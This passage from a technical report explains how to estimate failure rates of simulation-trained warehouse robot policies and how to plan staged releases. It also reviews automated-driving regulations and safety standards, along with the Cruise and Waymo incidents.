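ρ² = (c − a)² × p(1 − p) / [s(1 − s)]

Here p is the real failure rate, c is the share of real failures that also fail in simulation, a is the share of real successes that fail in simulation, and s is the share of all runs that fail in simulation. In the earlier example of a simulator that produced mostly false alarms, p is 0.001, c is 0.8 and a is 0.01, so s is 0.0108 and the correlation is about 0.24. Even unlimited simulations would reduce the variance by only 6 percent, so 200 pairs would give about the same precision as 212 real tests alone.

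For rare failures, the greatest possible reduction in variance is roughly the share of real failures that the simulation catches multiplied by the share of simulated failures that are real. Here that is 80 percent of 7 percent, or about 6 percent. If real failures become rarer and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the reduction almost disappears. At one failure in 100,000 runs, it is less than a tenth of a percent. To halve the variance at one failure per million runs, a simulator that catches 80 percent of the failures could raise only about one false alarm per two million runs.

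The developer is also unlikely to have any real failures from which to estimate the correction. At one failure per 1,000 runs, there is an 82 percent chance that 200 pairs contain no real failures. Suppose they contain none, and 1.08 percent of the 5,000 further simulations fail. If two of the 200 paired simulations also fail, the plain estimate is 1.08 − 1 = 0.08 percent, which is close to the true rate of 0.1 percent by luck. If only one fails, the estimate is 0.58 percent. If three fail, it is −0.42 percent, which is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative.

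Choosing β from the data doesn't solve this. With no real failures, the calculated covariance is zero, so β and the estimated failure rate are both zero. The estimated variance is also zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the robot never fails. By the zero-event bound, 200 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent.

A predictor can stay useful for rare events if it learns from enough of them. Iyanda and Arief trained one on 10,000 simulated days, most of them unusually hot or with high demand, and it removed about 60 percent of the variance even when power failures occurred only once per million days. When they trained it on 10,000 ordinary days instead, it removed 5 percent at one failure per 10,000 days and nothing when failures were rarer. But they could generate hundreds of failures because the system they treated as real was also a simulator, whereas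 a robot developer can't collect hundreds of real injuries.

The warehouse developer can stage situations that are hard but harmless. If the real robot fails in one hard test out of ten, the results of a simulator with the same catch and false-alarm rates have a correlation of 0.83 with the real results and can remove up to 69 percent of the variance. This gives a failure rate for hard situations only, so the developer has to weight it by how often those situations occur and estimate the rate for easier situations separately. Luo and colleagues suggest a related approach, treating deliberately chosen tests as a form of importance sampling, but leave it to future work.

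### Measuring distance instead of contact

Every test gives a minimum distance to the dummy, even if nothing touches it. Comparing simulated and real distances therefore shows how well the simulator predicts reality, even when no test fails. If the two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.9, the 200 pairs can give an estimate of the average distance as precise as one from about 900 real tests.

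The average distance is a poor indicator of contacts, though. If a robot usually stops 60 centimetres from a person but, once in 1,000 encounters, fails to detect the person and makes contact, those contacts lower the average by 0.6 millimetres. No set of staged tests would reveal such a small change. Luo and colleagues state that their method estimates averages and leaves out the extreme results that matter for safety.

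The developer could instead estimate how often the robot comes within 30 centimetres, then use near-miss extrapolation to estimate contacts. This brings back some of the difficulty with rare events, because simulated and real distances can match well overall but differ at the closest approaches. Iyanda and Arief show how much the variance reduction can shrink when two quantities follow a joint normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.98, using one quantity's extreme values can remove 54 percent of the variance in the estimate for a one-in-1,000 event in the other, but only 38 percent for a one-in-a-million event. With a correlation of 0.61, it removes less than 0.2 percent even for a one-in-1,000 event.

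*On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) extends the method from averages to quantiles, such as the distance that only 5 percent of approaches fall below. A quantile like this would suit the warehouse better than an average. But with 200 pairs, the 5 percent quantile depends mainly on the ten closest approaches, and the one-in-1,000 quantile is usually shorter than any distance measured in the tests.

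### Conditions for a valid correction

The correction is valid only if the developer draws the pairs of simulated and real tests at random from the operational domain. This excludes tests found by searching for failures and situations chosen because they are easy to stage. If the simulator is accurate in open aisles but misses many failures at shelf ends, pairs drawn only from open aisles will show almost no error to correct.

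All the tests and simulations must also use the same version of the policy. If the real results come from the old version and the simulated results from the new one, the difference between them includes both the simulator's error and the effect of the policy change. An improvement in the policy would then look like simulator error, and the correction would remove the improvement from the estimate.

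The further simulations must come from the same distribution as the pairs. Suppose half of the 5,000 simulated situations have no person in the aisle, so the simulated failure rate is 4.5 percent instead of 9. Adding the 5-point correction gives 9.5 percent instead of 14. More pairs wouldn't remove this error. The developer can check for it by comparing the simulator's results on the pairs with its results on the further situations. If the results differ by more than chance can explain, the two sets aren't comparable.

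SureSim's experiments met this condition only approximately. The real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a digital library. In the π0 test with moderate correlation, the average simulated score was 0.82 for copies of the real objects and 0.77 for the library objects, so the correction lowers the estimate of the real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. This adjustment is right if the real objects happened to be unusually easy, but wrong if the library contains a harder kind of object. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need a large collection of real objects with matching digital models, which doesn't yet exist.

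The pairs must also be separate from any tests that engineers used to tune the simulator, or the measured difference is likely to be too small.

### Estimates without exact pairs

Real trials can be hard to reproduce exactly in simulation. In a robot-arm experiment in *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) couldn't measure the positions of two cubes accurately enough to recreate each trial. They trained a network to predict from a photograph of the starting scene whether the robot would stack the cubes, using 5,000 simulated trials and then 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real scenes without running the robot.

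The estimate uses the network's average prediction for the 200 photographs in place of the average over further simulations, then corrects it using the real trials. To keep the correction fair, the researchers divide the real trials into groups and predict each group's results with a network trained on the other groups. This method consistently gave estimates with lower variance than the real trials alone.

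X4Val can also use results from earlier versions of a policy. In a driving experiment, the researchers had 1,000 results for each of five earlier versions and 200 for the current one. X4Val reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4 percent, making it about as precise as an estimate from 325 results for the current version alone. The "real" results in this test came from closed-loop simulation, so the saving on real roads could be different. In another experiment, using results from the United States reduced the variance in estimates of a driving policy's average path error in Germany by 15 to 20 percent.

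This would help the warehouse developer, which has few real results for each new version. The developer could train the predictor on the old versions' tests without assuming that the new version performs equally well. The correction would still have to come from the new version's own trials in the warehouse, so this method gives no estimate for a policy that hasn't yet run on a real robot.

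## Judging the evidence and releasing in stages

Suppose the warehouse developer asks the operator to release the new policy. The developer claims that the fleet will cause 0.4 injuries per million robot-hours, below the limit of one. The operator hires an independent assessor to check the claim.

The developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main calculation multiplies three numbers:

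| Quantity | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers stepping into a robot's path | 20,000 per million hours | Field logs |
| Share of these encounters that end in contact | 1 in 5,000 | Simulation, corrected with paired tests |
| Share of contacts that injure someone | 1 in 10 | Strikes on an instrumented dummy |

The result is four contacts per million hours, of which 0.4 cause an injury.

### Checking the claim

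This calculation covers only workers who step into a robot's path. A robot can also trap a hand against a shelf, or throw its load when it brakes. If each of these two dangers adds another 0.4 injuries per million hours, the total is 1.2 and the fleet exceeds the limit. The assessor also has to find out whether the figure depends on help from remote supervisors. If supervisors prevent half of all contacts, the injury rate doubles whenever the network fails.

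A simulator is trustworthy only over the range in which engineers have checked it. Suppose they measured braking at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, but the robots move faster than that in 12 percent of the simulated encounters. Even if the simulator is right about the slower encounters, the fleet will exceed its safety limit if more than about 1 in 370 of the faster ones really ends in contact. The developer can run more brake tests to rule this out. The operator can also cap the robots' speed at 1.5 metres per second to keep them within the tested range.

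The assessor then checks whether engineers last adjusted the simulator before or after they staged the physical tests. If they adjusted it afterward, they may have tuned it to match those tests. It is safer for the assessor to choose new situations and have the developer hand over the simulator's predictions before anyone runs the new physical tests.

Physical tests of whole encounters can't confirm a contact rate of 1 in 5,000. If the robot passes all 60 tests in a series, the assessor can rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent, which is 250 times the claimed rate. Testing one part at a time can get much closer. For example, a motorised rail could carry a dummy past the scanner every 20 seconds and complete 15,000 passes in about 83 hours. If the scanner detected the dummy every time, its miss rate would probably be below 1 in 5,000. The passes would have to cover many postures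 and kinds of clothing, because repeating the test under the same conditions adds little evidence.

The assessor also needs a range for the result, not just a best estimate. Suppose the number of encounters could be 25 percent higher than stated and the contact rate three times as high. The injury share comes from 30 strikes on the dummy, of which three exceeded the force limit, so the true share could be as high as 27 percent. Multiplying all three upper values gives four injuries per million hours, but the three errors are unlikely to be that large at the same time. If they are independent, the developer can combine them by taking the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root:

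√[(ln 1.25)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2.65)²] ≈ 1.49

Since e^1.49 is about 4.4, the upper bound is roughly 0.4 × 4.4, or 1.8 injuries per million hours. The best estimate meets the operator's limit, but the upper bound does not.

The same formula shows which evidence to improve. Counting encounters more precisely would barely change the upper estimate. Recording 300 dummy strikes instead of 30 would lower it to about 1.3, if the same proportion exceeded the force limit. It would fall below one only if the developer also narrowed the uncertainty in the contact rate from a factor of three to a factor of two.

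If the developer trained and tested the policy in the same simulator, the assessor should ask for results from a second simulator whose brake and sensor models are based on independent measurements. The assessor should also ask how many candidate policies the developer tried. Suppose 20 candidates all fail 10 percent of the time, and the developer tests each in 100 situations. The best will typically fail only four or five times by luck, so its score will understate the true failure rate by about half. New tests of the chosen policy would remove this bias.

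Finally, the assessor checks that the policy, hardware and building are still the ones the evidence covers. A new camera driver or a move to narrower aisles can invalidate one of the three numbers without affecting the others.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators of self-driving cars have taken much the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles adopted two regulations on automated driving, which have the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

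Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members each decide how to bring a rule into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an online record of the forum's proceedings, lists 12 votes in favour, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, and three abstentions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

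The rules place several duties on a manufacturer:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service.
- It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible.
- It must write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational domain.
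- After release, it must monitor the vehicles, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities.
- Each vehicle must record safety-related data in a form that investigators can retrieve.

For simulation, credibility means that the manufacturer understands what its tools can and can't reproduce. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, authorities would judge whether the simulator suits the claim and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. For instance, a manufacturer that used simulation to claim that its car stops for pedestrians in rain should expect to show how it checked the simulated sensors and brakes in rain.

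The rules set few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. Sidley notes that the draft required automated driving not to cause a collision but set no numerical performance limits.

This is sensible for learned policies, since a manufacturer could train a policy to pass a fixed list of tests without making it safe in other situations. But it gives the assessor wide discretion. One authority might accept 60 paired tests as proof of a simulator's accuracy, while another might require 600. This matters under the 1958 agreement because other members normally accept the first authority's approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' competencies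 also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles, the British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

The safety target is also open to interpretation. An automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Because no separate crash records exist for careful drivers, manufacturers have to model or estimate how often such drivers crash. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain its method, without presuming that any method is better. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, raised concerns about this comparison and called for requirements that authorities can assess and verify. The objection seems justified, because two manufacturers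 with identical cars could disagree about whether the cars meet the target if they modeled a careful driver differently.

Official guidance may settle some of these points. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules a possible vote for March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could enter into force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed letting assessors identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors could then check for the omissions that make a simulated failure rate too low.

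A European Commission proposal would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, if the tests stay within what the simulator can do (listed by GlobalAutoRegs among the April 2026 papers). At least some confirmatory tests should use a real car, because tests in the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat the simulator's errors.

The United States helped draft the rules and voted for the global version, but its manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. According to Sidley, the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, asked the public in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the proposed requirements were feasible and whether they conflicted with existing standards. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA has since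 begun updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

### The EU's rules for simulators

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has given the European Union its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It also requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. It sets criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", meaning the simulator and the models, data and software around it. It also gives parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use, so it leaves less of the test programme open.

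The criteria concern five properties of a simulator. In the warehouse, they would lead to questions like these:

| Property | Example for the warehouse simulator |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can it represent a wet floor or a swinging load? |
| Accuracy | How far do simulated stopping distances differ from measured ones? |
| Correctness | Do smaller time steps change the calculated contact force? |
| Usability | Do the engineers running it know its limits, and do they record every version? |
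| Fitness for purpose | Is it accurate enough for this claim in these aisles? |

An accurate simulator can still be unfit for a particular claim, because even a small error can reverse the result when a robot stops very close to a person.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains. The United Nations uses similar principles for driver-assistance systems, where a person remains responsible for the car. Manufacturers that have already followed these procedures will find much of the UN's new approach familiar. The methods are still developing. In November 2025, NHTSA presented research on how to verify and validate simulation models for automated driving.

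### Standards for other robots

Neither the UN rules nor the EU's vehicle regulation covers warehouse robots. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Industrial robot arms have their own standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025.

ISO 10218 relies mainly on protective functions that work whatever the robot's main program commands, such as a monitored speed limit or a stop when someone comes too close. The 2025 edition also took in earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Under that guidance, the robot must keep a protective distance of at least

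S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time and d the braking distance. C covers sensor errors and the distance a person can reach past the sensor's boundary. The guidance uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for v_h if the robot doesn't measure the person's speed. For a fully loaded warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², S is about 2.1 metres plus C.

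This formula doesn't depend on how the developer trained the policy. That makes the approach robust, because even an unpredictable policy can't prevent a properly working protective stop. But the standard helps little in judging whether a learned policy behaves sensibly within those limits, or whether a developer may replace physical tests with simulated ones. And because the standard concerns arms, the robot's moving base needs other standards, including ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

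Walking robots are harder to stop safely than fixed ones. Cutting the power is usually a safe way to stop an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot without power can fall on somebody. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. For such robots, a safe stop may mean stepping back or kneeling down, so the program that keeps the robot upright becomes part of the safety function. If that program is a policy trained in simulation, assessors have to include it in the safety case.

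The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety functions that depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The warehouse robot's picking policy probably wouldn't need this assessment, because a separate conventional controller makes the robot stop. A learned person detector that triggers the stop might need it, although its maker could argue that a network that no longer changes after training isn't self-evolving. The regulation has no criteria for simulators comparable to those for automated cars.

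The warehouse developer could follow the robot standards for protective stops and borrow the EU's five properties to assess its simulator. No regulator requires it to use those properties, but without them an assessor would have to invent a method.

### Failures after release

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The company recalled 950 cars.

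The warehouse developer has mainly tested whether its robots touch anyone. The Cruise case suggests that it should also test what they do in the seconds after contact. A robot that stops on a worker's foot, misclassifies the contact as a stuck wheel and applies more force could turn a harmless contact into a serious injury.

In autumn 2025, the Austin school district in Texas reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights to let children cross. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported several violations after the update and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools while children were boarding or leaving buses. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering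 more than 3,000 vehicles. The company said that the violations had caused no injuries and that its cars should have behaved better.

Both cases count against pre-release testing in general, but they don't show that a simulator was at fault. The school-bus case also shows the limits of crash statistics. NHTSA calls crash reports a primary source of information on possible defects in automated vehicles, but a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone produces no crash report. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with its cars' dangerous behaviour around school buses, because stopped school buses are a tiny part of the traffic the cars meet.

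A warehouse operator should give workers an easy way to report a robot, and investigate reports even when the robot's logs look normal. The operator also has to check that a software update fixes the problem. If the robots broke a rule in one of every 50 relevant encounters before the update, 20 encounters without a violation afterwards are weak evidence of improvement, because the old software would have had a 67 percent chance of the same result. About 150 in a row without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate has fallen.

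Systems for assessing safety in use across whole vehicle fleets are still immature. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment of automated vehicles as conceptual and not yet operational.

### Widening the warehouse release

The operator can limit the harm from undetected faults by releasing the new policy gradually. It should raise the speed, area and number of robots separately where possible, so that engineers can tell which change caused a problem. Suppose that the old policy, run under the same limits, averages one approach within 0.3 metres of a person per 1,000 hours. The stages could look like this:

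| Stage | Robots and exposure | Limits | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 robots, 1,000 hours (25 days) | 0.8 m/s, two quiet aisles, day shift, an attendant nearby | No contacts, and every stop within the safety layer's assumed distance |
| 2 | 20 robots, 10,000 hours (about a month) | 0.8 m/s, all approved aisles, both shifts | No injuries and at most 15 close approaches |
| 3 | 20 robots, 10,000 hours (about a month) | 1.5 m/s, all approved aisles, both shifts | The same as stage 2 |
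| 4 | 100 robots, 100,000 hours (about two months) | The same as stage 3 | No injuries and at most 117 close approaches |
| 5 | All 200 robots | The same as stage 3 | Monitoring continues |

The limits on close approaches allow for random variation. In stages 2 and 3, a policy as safe as the old one would have ten close approaches on average and a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit of 15. A policy that came close to people twice as often would have only a 16 percent chance of staying within it. Stage 4 has ten times the exposure, so it can detect smaller differences. A policy with 30 percent more close approaches than the old one would pass that stage only about one time in seven.

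The operator should set the hours for each stage in advance, so that a dangerous policy doesn't get extra chances to pass. The operator should also run the old policy alongside the new one in the same aisles, because a seasonal rush could otherwise make the new policy look worse than it is.

Lower speed makes the early stages safer. A fully loaded robot needs 24 centimetres to stop from 0.8 metres per second, compared with 71 centimetres from 1.5. If it still hits someone, it has less than a third of the kinetic energy. But a good record at 0.8 metres per second is weak evidence of how the policy behaves at 1.5, so the operator needs stage 3 before sending out more robots.

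The number of robots matters mainly because problems take time to discover. Suppose the new policy would cause 100 injuries per million hours at full speed, which is 100 times the limit, and the operator needs a week to learn of an injury and trace it to a robot. During that week, the whole fleet would injure about two more people, while 20 robots would most likely injure nobody else.

Stages 1 to 4 add up to 121,000 hours. If nobody is hurt in that time, the operator can rule out only injury rates above about 25 per million hours. A successful trial therefore doesn't prove that the fleet meets its limit, and the decision to run all 200 robots still depends on the safety case.

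### When to stop

Before the release begins, the operator should also decide which events will stop it. Otherwise, people under pressure to ship orders will have to decide after an incident whether it was serious enough to stop the release.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An injury, or a robot that keeps pushing after touching someone | Stop every robot running the new policy |
| A contact or close pass that a worker reports but the robot didn't log | Stop the affected group until engineers know why the sensors missed it |
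| A robot that needs more distance to stop than the safety layer assumes | Remove that robot and test the brakes of others of the same age |
| More close approaches than the stage allows | Go back to the previous stage |
| Repeated takeovers for the same reason | Stay at the current stage until engineers find the cause |

If a robot fails to detect a person, that is a reason to stop the whole group of robots even if nobody was hurt, because the policy, the safety layer and the near-miss statistics may all depend on the same sensor. A worn brake is more likely to affect only one robot, but it is still a reason to check others.

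Stopping many robots at once can be dangerous, because they might block a fire exit or hold heavy boxes above an aisle. The operator needs a tested procedure for bringing them to safe positions, and a copy of the old policy ready to run. Regulators are considering a similar problem with automated cars. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

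### Retesting after updates

After a change, the developer has to repeat the tests whose results it could affect. New tyres require new brake tests, but not another study of how often workers step out in front of robots. New camera software requires detection tests in dark and bright aisles. If the operator rearranges the shelves, dangerous encounters may double even if the robots perform exactly as before, so the developer has to count them again.

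Retraining the policy can change its behaviour in any situation, including ones the engineers didn't mean to affect. The developer should treat every retrained policy as a new one and repeat the reserved near-miss tests, the search for failures and the paired tests. The assessor should agree in advance what counts as a minor update, because the developer will otherwise be tempted to call every update minor.

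Releasing in stages conflicts with frequent retraining. The first four stages take about five months, so a developer that retrains every quarter would replace each version before it reached the whole fleet. The developer could save some time by running the next version silently on the robots while the current one is still in stage 4. Even so, retraining twice a year seems more realistic than four times.

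An urgent repair is harder to schedule. If engineers discovered that the current policy doesn't recognise people in new reflective vests, a five-month release would leave robots running with the fault, while an immediate release to all 200 robots could introduce a worse one. The operator can instead reduce the risk straight away by withdrawing the vests or slowing the robots, then release the repair in stages. If neither measure is enough, the operator should stop the robots in aisles where people work until the repair has passed its tests.
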